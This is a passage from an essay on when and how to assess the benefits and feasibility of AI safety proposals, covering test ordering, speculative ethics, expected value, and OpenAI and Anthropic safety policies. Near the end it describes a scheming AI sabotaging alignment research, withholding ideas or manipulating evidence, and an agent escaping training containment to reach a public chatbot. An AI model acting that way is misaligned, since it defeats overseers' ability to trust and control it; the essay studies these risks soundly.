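The programme's results in physical domains are modest so far. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models, and identified promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners on systems they could use. This is useful preparation, but the team hasn't yet built an AI that runs a supply chain under a guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds called the whole agenda vaporware and said he would love to see a demonstration. One defender thought this unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old. That defence is weaker two years after the paper, though ARIA's cancelled second phase might have produced a demonstration.

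Success in the eight security projects would make verified software seem more feasible, and perhaps also the verifier in other versions of guaranteed safe AI. It would be much weaker evidence for applications involving rivers, viruses or people. Evidence on those has to come from elsewhere, starting with the original application projects. ARIA is letting these run to their scheduled end and may extend them for a few teams that have made exceptional progress.

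## When should the assessment of benefits wait?

If ARIA had spent longer assessing the benefits of its original plan before the programme began, it might have discovered how much they depended on international agreement about gatekeepers. But it would have had less time to find out whether anyone could build the system. Evaluators with limited time have to decide which question to examine first, and whether to assess the benefits yet.

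### Which test should come first?

Suppose a proposal has to pass two independent tests, and evaluators drop it as soon as it fails one. Each test has a cost, c, and a probability, q, that a proposal fails it. The average cost depends on the order:

*Test 1 first: c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂. Test 2 first: c₂ + (1 − q₂)c₁.*

*Test 1 first is cheaper if q₁c₂ > q₂c₁, which is the same as c₁/q₁ < c₂/q₂.*

The ratio c/q is the average cost of rejecting one proposal, so the test with the lower ratio should come first. L. G. Mitten published this rule in 1960 in research on industrial testing. *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, by Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, describes the general case, in which a manufactured item must pass several tests and inspection stops at the first failure.

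| | Benefits review | Feasibility study |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 2 weeks | 40 weeks |
| Proposals that fail | 30% | 80% |
| Cost per rejection | 6.7 weeks | 50 weeks |

Evaluators should review benefits first, even though the feasibility study rejects 80% of proposals and the benefits review rejects only 30%. The benefits review takes 2 weeks and the feasibility study takes 40, so the assessment takes an average of 2 + 0.7 × 40 = 30 weeks if they start with benefits, compared with 40 + 0.2 × 2 = 40.4 weeks if they start with feasibility. With the other figures unchanged, the benefits review should wait only if it takes more than 15 weeks or rejects fewer than 4% of proposals.

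Some feasibility checks take much less time than a full study. A forecaster could tell the town council in an afternoon that nobody can predict floods a month ahead. If a one-week check of this kind rejected 40% of proposals, it would take 2.5 weeks per rejection and should come before the benefits review. Adding it would reduce the average time per proposal from 30 weeks to 19.

The same proposals may tend to fail more than one test. With only two tests, the rule still holds, because the time spent on the second depends only on how many proposals pass the first. With three or more, evaluators need to know what share of proposals each test rejects among those that passed the earlier tests. Suppose a second one-week check would reject 40% of proposals on its own, but mostly finds the same faults as the first. If it rejects only 5% of the proposals that remain, it takes 20 weeks per rejection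 and should come after the benefits review.

The order of the feasibility study and the benefits review matters more if the result of one changes what the other should find. When the benefits depend on the method, an early review may reach a verdict that no longer fits once someone has chosen a method. Evaluators can correct some of these errors by repeating the review for proposals that pass the feasibility study. Only 14% would pass, so the average time per proposal would rise from 30 weeks to about 30.3.

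A repeated review can't recover proposals that evaluators wrongly rejected the first time. Suppose an early review of 100 proposals wrongly rejects 7 of the 70 with good targets. Starting with the benefits would then save 1,320 weeks but lose, on average, 1.4 of the 14 proposals that deserved to pass both tests. That saves about 940 weeks, or 18 years of one person's work, for each sound proposal lost. The time saved would not be worth it if one of the lost proposals could have prevented a catastrophe. An early review should therefore reject a proposal only for reasons that would hold on every live path, as they did for the town's wall.

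Proposals that fail can also come back in a different form, as debate did. Kumar and colleagues study the industrial equivalent, in which a manufacturer can rework a failed item. If failure is likely to change an AI proposal's target, the case for reviewing its benefits early is stronger, because a 40-week study of the old target might become useless.

### Would the answer change a choice?

The ordering rule assumes that both tests are worth doing. An assessment is worth making now only if its result could change a choice that someone has to make now. The *value of information* is the average improvement in that choice, before subtracting the cost of the assessment.

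Suppose the council can pay an engineer to look for either a site for a reservoir or a new design of flood wall. It values the search for a reservoir at 4 million euros. The search for a wall has a 70% chance of being worth 8 million and a 30% chance of producing a wall that would flood the village opposite, in which case it is worth minus 2 million. Without more information, the council would choose the wall, for an average benefit of 5 million. If the council could learn from a review beforehand whether the wall would flood the village, it could switch to the reservoir in that case, and the average would rise to 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8 million. The review is therefore worth up to 1.8 million.

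If the search for a reservoir were worth 9 million, the council would choose it whatever the review found, so the review would be worth nothing. In both versions, the council is only choosing which method to look for, since nobody has a design for the wall or a site for the reservoir. A review of the benefits can still improve that choice.

### Nordmann's objection

Philosophers have argued about whether such early reviews are a good use of anyone's time. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised ethicists who debated brain implants and technologies for living indefinitely. His main argument has four steps:

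1. These debates begin with an "if", a technology that nobody has shown to be likely.
2. As the debate continues, people forget the "if" and treat the consequences as something they have to deal with now.
3. Ethical attention is scarce.
4. Debates about incredible futures therefore take attention away from technologies that are already changing people's lives.

The second step is the distinctive one. Nordmann accepts that *if* people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder, but he objects when this becomes the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder. In a less extreme case, according to the draft minutes of a workshop, paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute through a brain–computer interface in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and at a similar rate of progress the interfaces might match natural speech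 by 2020. Nordmann replied that nobody had established a trend from spelling out words by concentration to communicating thoughts. He thought deep-brain stimulation, which was already altering patients' movements and moods, deserved more attention.

Evaluators can guard against this by always stating a conditional benefit with its condition. But they can't stop other people from repeating the benefit without the condition. Even LawZero's announcement left out the assumptions in its paper.

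Nordmann also has to decide which futures are incredible, and such judgments can be wrong. One of his examples is Nick Bostrom's argument that people should consider the possibility of someone building human-level AI within 50 years, because nobody could be sure that it would not exist by 2050. Nordmann was right that a lack of proof against something is not evidence for it. But his example is now a poor one, since governments spend tens of millions of pounds on containing very capable AI. Ethicists who had waited until the idea seemed credible would have had much less time to prepare.

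He also objects that people can't intelligibly imagine themselves as something other than they are. He aims this objection at plans to transform human beings, so it hardly applies to AI safety proposals, which mostly concern what machines would do to people as they are now.

Nordmann welcomes improbable scenarios as thought experiments, as long as nobody mistakes them for forecasts. He also wants critics to examine the visions behind research that already receives funding, and to ask whether the claims are credible and whether the technology would solve a recognised problem, which is a question about benefits. LawZero's predictor and ARIA's toolkit would both qualify for such an assessment, even though much of the method is unsettled.

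It isn't always clear whether a scenario is a thought experiment or the basis for a recommendation. A commentary from the Oxford Martin School gives the example of some ethicists who want to advise schools or aviation authorities on drugs that improve thinking, but argue from hypothetical versions with exaggerated features. Rueda (2023), in *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, recommends that authors say whether they are running a thought experiment or giving practical advice. He thinks pure "what if" reasoning can be valuable for testing principles, but that practical advice should usually draw on scientific evidence and systematic work on plausible futures.

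### Roache's reply

Rebecca Roache defended speculation in 2008. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, who disagree with her, summarise her main argument as follows:

1. Some speculative possibilities could do great good or great harm.
2. People should find out which possibilities are good and which are harmful, so that they can pursue or avoid them, and this requires ethical judgement.
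3. People should therefore give ethical consideration to future possibilities.

Roache argues that without this, science would develop with no moral guidance, and scientists could waste resources on solutions that turn out to be morally problematic. Her examples include carbon capture, which people imagined as a response to global warming before they developed it.

King and colleagues accept the first premise but argue that the conclusion leaves open which possibilities deserve attention. Nobody could evaluate them all, because there are infinitely many. King and colleagues would concentrate on those that matter most morally and are most likely to happen. They also point out that global warming is a present problem, so even opponents of speculation can accept work on carbon capture. Much work on AI safety also addresses a present problem, as the attack on Hugging Face shows, so these opponents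 can accept it too.

Evaluators can wait to assess benefits until someone asks for money, staff or permission. The objection that there are infinitely many possible futures to consider is sound, but waiting leaves a finite list of proposals, which a quick review can shorten.

Roache rejects even the more modest rule that ethicists should ignore highly unlikely outcomes. Her best example is a child trapped in a cave. People will send a rescue team even if it probably won't find the child alive, because so much is at stake. This seems right, and it shows that low feasibility alone is a poor reason to dismiss a proposal. But saving the child would obviously be good, so the effort goes into the search rather than into assessing the benefit. With many AI proposals, the value of success is also in doubt.

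Rueda adds that present problems don't deserve priority merely because they are present. A headache today matters less than advanced cancer a year from now. He would compare problems by their size and intensity. He also notes that some ethicists can work on immediate issues while others work on later ones.

Both sides agree that attention is scarce, which is also the reason for the ordering rule. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, warned that the ethics of nanotechnology could become "speculative ethics". According to Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, Nordmann and Rip wanted "reality checks" on the technology before any ethical evaluation. This is good advice when the check is quick. Nordmann complained, for example, that a newspaper called a forecast about memory enhancement and brain implants far from far-fetched without consulting cognitive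 scientists, and a few phone calls could have resolved much of the question. But when the check would take years, it is better to start with a two-week review if that could show the target isn't worth having.

### Standards that people are unlikely to meet

A different defence of early assessment comes from political philosophy. In *Utopophobia* (2020), David Estlund argues that a standard of justice isn't defective just because people are unlikely to meet it. His reasoning is roughly this:

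1. People may be able to do something even though they almost certainly won't.
2. If unwillingness cancelled a moral requirement, people could escape their duties by being selfish enough. A man who dumps his rubbish by the road can't excuse himself by saying that he will never bring himself to stop.
3. The low probability that people will meet a standard is therefore no evidence that the standard is wrong.

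Developers could all agree to use gatekeepers for powerful AI, as ARIA suggests, but they probably won't. On Estlund's view, their reluctance doesn't show that the arrangement would be bad or that they have no duty to adopt it.

Estlund distinguishes standards like this from practical proposals, which have to take people's likely behaviour into account. Most AI safety approaches are practical proposals, because they need resources that could be used elsewhere. Their obstacles are also often technical, and Estlund's argument about unwillingness doesn't help when people are willing but unable to do something, such as predict floods a month ahead.

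His argument does help evaluators avoid the common mistake of counting the same doubt twice. An evaluator who thinks a target is unlikely to be reached may also give it a low score for conditional benefit. Low feasibility can be a good reason to postpone estimating the benefit, but not to lower the estimate.

### What programme evaluators do

Lucivero and colleagues take a position between Nordmann's and Roache's. They divide the promises about a new technology into claims that it will work, that people will use it, and that it will meet a real need. One of their examples is a chip that would let men test their sperm at home. Its developers said it would count the cells reliably, that men could use it in private, and that it would make diagnosis less awkward and cheaper.

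Each claim needs a different kind of scrutiny. Lucivero and colleagues suggest checking the technical claims in laboratories and scientific journals, where researchers have to convince their peers, instead of relying on press releases meant to attract support. They find that technical claims are often too bold, while claims about desirability are too cautious because they tend to assume that people's values will stay the same. An evaluator therefore needs to question whether the chip will work and also imagine what it would change, including people's values.

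In the 1970s Joseph Wholey and his colleagues at the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, developed *evaluability assessment*, a short study that helps evaluators of public programmes decide whether to begin a full evaluation. The evaluators check whether the programme has clear goals, whether its activities could plausibly achieve them, whether the necessary data can be obtained, and whether anyone would use the findings. If the results are poor, managers can revise the programme before paying for a full evaluation.

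The 2018 proposal for debate would have done well on most of these questions. It had a clear goal and a plausible mechanism, and its authors would have used the findings to improve the rules. Its weak point was data, because few AI systems could argue in ordinary language at the time. Hubinger's plan to reward many agents for cooperating would have failed on the first question, since nobody had specified what kind of agent should result. Spending a day on these four questions could save several weeks of work on a nearly meaningless estimate.

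Programme evaluators also distinguish two reasons why a programme may not produce the hoped-for results, an idea associated with Edward Suchman and Carol Weiss. Suppose the town texts flood warnings to residents so that they can carry their belongings upstairs, but its losses don't fall. If most of the texts never arrived, that is an *implementation failure*, and the council has learned little about whether warnings help. If residents received the texts and moved everything, but most of the damage was to the buildings, that is a *theory failure*, because the council carried out its plan but the plan was based on a wrong idea.

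A theory failure is a reason to lower the estimate of conditional benefit, because people reached the target and it did less good than expected. An implementation failure is mainly a reason to lower the estimate of feasibility. The modest results of Carro and colleagues' debates are weak evidence of how well the full proposal would work, because the debaters had no training in the game. Obfuscated arguments are closer to a theory failure, because the participants in those debates followed the rules and the dishonest side could still win.

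Supporters of a proposal can misuse this distinction by blaming every bad result on poor implementation. To prevent that, evaluators should write down before the test what counts as carrying out the plan. If the council had decided that the scheme was in place once 90% of households received the texts, nobody could later move the threshold to 99%.

### When to wait

An evaluator should wait to judge the benefits if nobody can state the target, if the approach would help on some of the implementation paths still open but do harm on others, or if no current decision depends on the answer. These conditions are harder to apply than they sound.

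In 2015, corrigibility was too vaguely defined for an estimate of its benefit to mean much. Soares and colleagues clarified part of the definition by asking what people would want from an agent with a shutdown button, which is already a question about benefits. If they had put off all thought about benefits until the definition was clear, it might have stayed vague. Evaluators of a similarly vague proposal should postpone the estimate but keep working on the description.

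Nanotechnology is a difficult case for the condition about live paths. In 1986 Eric Drexler described tiny machines that could copy themselves and might turn the world into "grey goo". King and colleagues write that this scenario came to dominate public ideas of the field, and probably took attention from more useful questions such as whether nanomaterials are toxic. Drexler later accepted that manufacturing on this scale doesn't need self-replicating machines. Because the danger came from one method, people should have waited to judge the whole field, but they didn't need to wait to warn about self-replicating machines. Similarly, people can already warn developers not to train a Scientist AI on the results of its own answers, even if they can't yet say whether the proposal as a whole would do good.

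ARIA's security programme does not necessarily meet the last condition. ARIA has already chosen the projects, so a new review of their benefits would come too late to affect that choice, but it could still be useful if ARIA can redirect the projects between sprints. A team considering applying for the later round also needs an answer before the cut-off. In cases like these, the review should finish shortly before the next choice, so that its account of the default outcome is still up to date.

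### When not to wait

An evaluator should assess a proposal's benefits before its implementation path is settled if the review would take little effort, could rule the proposal out, or would guide the search for a method.

A quick review saves effort only if a mistake in it would be easy to correct, because people may act on its conclusions. In 1999 Francis Collins, who directed the American genome research institute, imagined a 23-year-old patient in 2010 whose doctor would use a set of genetic tests to prescribe drugs against heart disease. Such a story takes little time to write, but King and colleagues report that optimistic predictions like this one were followed by disappointment. Some researchers now ask whether the money would have done more good in campaigns against smoking and obesity. The Human Genome Project also spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions. This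 was much more expensive than writing a story, but King and colleagues think it helped people prepare guidelines and laws, even though the timetable was wrong.

Almost any review could rule a proposal out, so this condition needs a minimum probability. With the figures in the earlier example, a benefits review should come first if it has at least a 4% chance of rejecting the proposal. A benefits review of STEM AI would easily meet that threshold, given Hubinger's worry about its inventions. But a rejection on those grounds would assume that other systems weren't about to make the same inventions. The evaluator should record this assumption with the rejection, so that others know when to reopen the case.

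The most common reason to assess benefits early is to guide research. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, argue that speculation can identify research questions before a technology exists. They discuss artificial placentas, which can't yet replace pregnancy. Writers who imagined these devices in today's hospitals saw that some women might freely choose whether to use them while others might be pressured. People who design or regulate the devices could look for safeguards against that pressure now.

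Guidance of this kind can also lead researchers away from a good method. The five conditions for a shutdown button exclude shutdown-seeking AI from the start. If Goldstein and Robinson are right to play down its risk of manipulation, researchers who followed the conditions strictly would have ignored a promising method. It makes sense to use an early review to allocate most of the effort, while leaving a little for methods that do poorly in it.

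There are often reasons both to wait and to start on the same proposal. The Scientist AI, for example, does harm on some paths and good on others, which is a reason to wait, but reviewing those paths now would help LawZero decide which version to work on. In such cases, the evaluator should start the review immediately, publish its findings on each path, and leave the overall verdict open until it is clearer which path developers will take.

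## How should both assessments enter a decision?

The same estimates of a proposal's conditional benefit and feasibility can be a reason to explore it and a reason not to pay to build it, while being almost irrelevant to whether anyone should rely on it.

For decisions about money, the usual starting point is expected value:

*V = p × B − C*

Here p is feasibility, B is the conditional benefit and C is the cost. If the benefit differs between implementation paths, the sum over paths replaces p × B. The cost should include whatever the same staff and money would have achieved elsewhere, and any harm the work does even if it fails, such as teaching others to build a dangerous system. The whole project is worth doing if V is positive, and it may still be worth starting if V is negative.

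### When a losing project deserves a start

Suppose a foundation is considering a programme to train AI debaters. The programme has a 20% chance of success, which would be worth 60 million euros. The training would cost 20 million. A study costing 1 million would come first, to estimate how many important questions have stable arguments, in which small errors rarely change the conclusion. If the foundation committed to both steps, it would expect to lose 9 million, since 0.2 × 60 − 21 = −9.

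But the foundation can wait for the results of the study before it decides on the training:

| Result of the study | Chance of this result | Chance that training then succeeds | Value of going on (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most questions have stable arguments | 20% | 80% | 0.8 × 60 − 20 = 28 |
| Few do | 80% | 5% | 0.05 × 60 − 20 = −17 |

It should pay for the training only if the result is good, and otherwise stop, having lost only 1 million. Starting is therefore worth 0.2 × 28 − 1 = 4.6 million on average, even though the overall chance of success is still 20%.

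The economists Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman analysed projects like this in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (1981). In their model, each stage costs money and reveals something about the final benefit. The funder can stop after any stage, but the benefit arrives only if the funder completes the project. Roberts and Weitzman showed that the first stage can be worth funding even if completing the project regardless of what each stage reveals would lose money on average.

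Uncertainty about the benefit can make a first stage more attractive. Suppose developers know how to build either of two systems for 20 million euros. One is certain to be worth 15 million, so nobody should build it. The other has a 25% chance of being worth 60 million and is otherwise worth nothing, so its average benefit is also 15 million. If a study costing 1 million could show whether the second system would be worth 60 million or nothing, starting with the study would be worth 0.25 × (60 − 20) − 1 = 9 million on average. An evaluator who reported only the average benefits would make the two systems look equally unpromising, so it's better to report the range as well.

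This reasoning assumes the funder is willing to stop. ARIA cancelled the next phase of its machine-learning strand, but a foundation that has already hired a team may find stopping harder. In the debate example, starting is a mistake if there is more than about a 34% chance that the foundation would pay for the training even after a bad result. The study also has to be informative. If training had a 20% chance of success whatever the study found, the foundation would never train the debaters, and the 1 million spent on the study would be wasted.

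Other people can still use the results of an abandoned AI safety project. If others learned from the study how to train more persuasive systems, and the expected harm exceeded 4.6 million, even the first stage would not be worth funding.

### Relying on something that doesn't exist yet

Suppose a company wants to release a model whose safety depends on debate training. Releasing it now would produce 10 units of benefit if the training worked and cause 1,000 units of harm if it didn't. The company should wait unless it is at least 99% sure that the training worked, because 1,000 ÷ 1,010 is about 0.99. Doubling the benefit to 20 would lower the threshold only to 98%.

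The company needs to know the probability that its existing method works in the model it is about to release. The 20% feasibility estimate can't replace that probability, because it is about whether anyone will find a working method. Even if researchers were 95% sure of finding one within five years, that would not make the model safer to release today.

The gain is only what the company achieves by releasing the model now instead of waiting for better evidence. Even if the model could cure diseases, that wouldn't by itself make the gain far more than 10, because most of the cures would still be available a year later. The gain is larger if a less careful rival would go ahead in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic both give a version of this argument in their safety policies.

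### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) associates safety cases with the decision to *deploy* a system. OpenAI wants the argument made earlier, which makes sense because a model can do serious harm during development, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

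OpenAI's training safety guidelines include several ways to stop a run, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone from another team looks for gaps in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these practices into effect when it published them.

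These rules require OpenAI to base its argument on safeguards that exist, which can differ from one stage to the next, so OpenAI doesn't need to have solved alignment. In its November 2026 update, *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company acknowledged that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It therefore relies heavily on containment and monitoring during training, and trains frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI can keep funding alignment research for what it might achieve, while basing its safety cases for current models mainly on other protections.

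Containment can fail too. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that one agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it shouldn't depend on sandboxes alone.

OpenAI had already handled one decision in stages. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller ones to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. OpenAI also kept many other workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard. The smaller runs served the same purpose as the foundation's study, but a mistake at the next stage could have harmed people outside the company.

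The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity. The leaders with vetoes also work for the company that a pause would hurt. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the plan would be enough, but thought it would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it.

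### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic made a stronger promise in 2023. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy described safeguards for the next generations of models in detail but left those for much more capable models largely undefined. Even so, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It made this commitment without knowing what those safeguards would be or whether it could build them.

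The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer contains that general promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic recommends that any company with such a system make a strong argument that users, thieves, employees and the AI itself are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse its internal AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish the results. It says it can't guarantee on its own that AI this advanced will be safe.

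Anthropic is therefore committing itself to look for safeguards at a level where it thinks every company should already have them. Even the goals in its published safety roadmap are targets against which it will grade itself, not hard commitments. It has kept some conditional promises about systems at this level:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a system, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it can make a strong safety argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
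| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a system, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race where some competitors have weak safeguards. If Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by the danger from others, it has to publish a comparison with its competitors and an account of the benefits. If that reasoning plays a major part in the decision, its board and the trust that helps govern the company must approve the report. Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times by July, when it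 reached version 3.4, so anyone who depends on a particular promise should check the current text.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. The company had found it unexpectedly hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer studies finished only after more powerful models were available. Governments had also moved slowly, and some safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that RAND's highest security standard was not currently achievable. Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

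Anthropic's main argument is that the risk to society depends on every developer. It says that if careful companies pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. This argument depends partly on how much a pause would raise the risk from the remaining companies. Suppose five companies each create an independent 2% chance of catastrophe, for a total of about 9.6%. If one pauses, the total falls to about 7.8%. But if its absence makes the other four less careful and raises the risk from each to 2.5%, the total returns to about 9.6%. Anthropic doesn't estimate how large this effect would be.

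If all five companies reasoned this way, none would pause and the total would stay at 9.6%, though a joint pause would remove it. This is the most serious criticism of the new policy, because every company can cite the others as a reason not to pause. Anthropic replies that admitting this problem is better than retaining a promise it might be unable to honour. That makes the policy more realistic about what is feasible, but a missing safeguard is now less likely to stop development than under the old promise.

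Both companies have since slowed down temporarily without a common rule. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed early training of new models by six weeks. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its pause as a reason for common standards. On 30 November it proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

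This would help with the five-company problem if everyone complied, but InfoCom notes that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits. OpenAI also wants to define the limits partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures.

### What happens when people score both dimensions

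Some research funders already ask reviewers to score importance and method separately. Reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) used to give most applications an overall score and scores on five criteria, including *significance* (whether the problem matters) and *approach* (whether the methods are sound). Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016) studied more than 123,700 applications made between 2010 and 2013 and found that the approach score was the main predictor of the overall score and of funding, while significance mattered less.

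This result has several possible explanations. Reviewers may care more about methods, or they may find it easier to point to a faulty method than to say how much a problem matters. If nearly every applicant chooses an important problem, significance scores will be similar and can't predict much. Some reviewers may also reach an overall verdict first and then choose scores to fit it.

NIH grouped its review criteria into three factors for applications due from 25 January 2025. Reviewers give one score for the importance of the research (significance and innovation) and another for rigour and feasibility (approach). They judge expertise and resources only as sufficient or not. But they still give an overall score and decide how to weigh the factors, so a reviewer can score importance separately and then largely ignore it in the overall score.

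If evaluators of AI safety proposals behave like the earlier NIH reviewers, they will mark down any proposal whose method is unsettled, however large its conditional benefit. That may be sensible when deciding whether to fund a large system, but it could lead them to reject a cheap first stage that is worth funding. They can reduce this risk by writing down, before scoring begins, which decision the scores are for.

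O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 specialists on the importance and tractability of 105 AI safety research areas. The survey is a useful summary of opinion, but it covered about twice as many areas as it had respondents, so the score for any one area may depend on a few people. Tractability, meaning how much progress more work would bring, also differs slightly from feasibility, because more work on an area might bring steady progress without ever producing a complete method.

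Combining ratings of this kind can also mislead. On a scale from 1 to 5, one area can look at most five times as important as another, even if success there would prevent a thousand times as much harm. Multiplying the ratings would rank an area rated 5 for importance and 1 for tractability below one rated 3 and 2. That order might be wrong if the first area's benefit were a thousand times larger. Rough estimates of the actual benefits and probabilities are harder to produce than ratings, but they show differences this large.

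### Can evaluators recognise a good proposal?

Both assessments assume that evaluators can tell good proposals from bad ones. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI at the time, took an optimistic view in 2022, arguing that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Someone who couldn't design a phone can usually tell which of two phones works better, and a mathematician can check a proof they would never have found. If alignment research is similar, AI systems could propose ideas and people could choose the best ones.

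johnswentworth is among those who deny that this holds in general. Anyone can write a program that finishes, for example, but no procedure can tell of every program whether it will finish. People who buy a phone may also miss a fault that they don't know to look for, such as a security hole. Obfuscated arguments in debate are a similar case.

Both sides have good examples, which suggests that the answer depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes three kinds:

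- *Number-go-up* research succeeds if a clear measurement improves. The coins that Cullen and colleagues' agents collected are a measurement of this kind.
- *Normal science* depends on experiments or mathematics, for which people have well-established methods of evaluation. Carro and colleagues' trials of debate belong here, as do Nayebi's proofs.
- *Conceptual research* depends mainly on people thinking about an argument. Philosophy and futurism are typical examples, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record of reaching agreement in such fields much weaker.

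The corrected theorem on prover-estimator debate fits this account. Researchers had an accepted mathematical way to find and fix the mistake in the first version, but they have no comparable way to settle how much a working debate system would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Even a precise measurement can depend on a conceptual judgement, as in the dispute over how to measure the usefulness of the randomising agents.

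Researchers can test much of feasibility once someone has sketched a method. Conditional benefit often depends on what competitors, governments and future AI systems would do, so estimating it is closer to conceptual research. A funder who assesses the two separately may give feasibility more weight simply because the evidence for it is better. Giving the benefit a wider range would be more accurate, and as in the example of the two systems, a wider range can be a reason to pay for a study.

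Evaluation also has to be accurate, not just easier than generation. Suppose 5 out of 100 proposals are good, and evaluators judge each one correctly 80% of the time. They will accept 4 of the good proposals and 19 of the bad ones, so only about 17% of what they accept will be good. Requiring proposals to pass a second, independent review of the same accuracy would raise this to about 46%. But reviewers of conceptual work may share blind spots, which would make the second review much less helpful.

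### Handing the research to AI

The ability to evaluate research matters more if AI systems produce most of it. Carlsmith is interested in an AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", borrowing a term from Leike (an MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version of a product that does its job). His case for aiming at it first runs roughly as follows:

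1. Building such an AI is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and probably much easier.
2. If people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could therefore build this system too, and it would speed up the rest of the work.
3. If they couldn't do it unaided, the system might still help them succeed.

The first step is the most open to dispute, as Carlsmith acknowledges. Even if it holds, people still have to know whether the system's research is any good. They can evaluate the output, perhaps with help from other AIs, or the process, by studying how the AI behaves on tasks people can check. Carlsmith doubts that help from AI will always be enough. He finds it hard to see, for instance, how it would let average online workers assess new research in string theory.

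He proposes automating experimental alignment research first, because people can evaluate it best. The automated researchers would then do a huge amount of work testing and improving the methods for evaluating everything else, including conceptual research. This order seems sensible, but the last step still needs evidence that an AI that does honest, competent work on checkable tasks will do the same on tasks that nobody can check well.

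That evidence is much harder to get if the AI is *scheming*, or secretly working against its overseers to gain power. Such an AI might sabotage its research or withhold its best ideas. In the earlier example, evaluators made mistakes on 20% of proposals at random. A scheming AI could search for bad proposals that they would accept, then submit only those, so evaluators would need much higher standards. Carlsmith also warns of shortages, such as too few examples of good alignment research to learn from and too little time to do the work. He thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely, but finds it "unfortunately plausible" that they will fail because of problems with evaluation, scheming or resources.

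The prospect of automated research affects the three decisions differently. It can make proposals that need many experiments more feasible, which may justify a first stage that looked hopeless when people had to do all the work. It is a weaker reason to pay for building now, since the same work may soon cost less, as Dalrymple concluded when ARIA dropped its machine-learning phase. A company that uses automated researchers to show that its next model is safe is already relying on them. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers should meet very high standards of evidence and consider that the AI may have manipulated the evidence.
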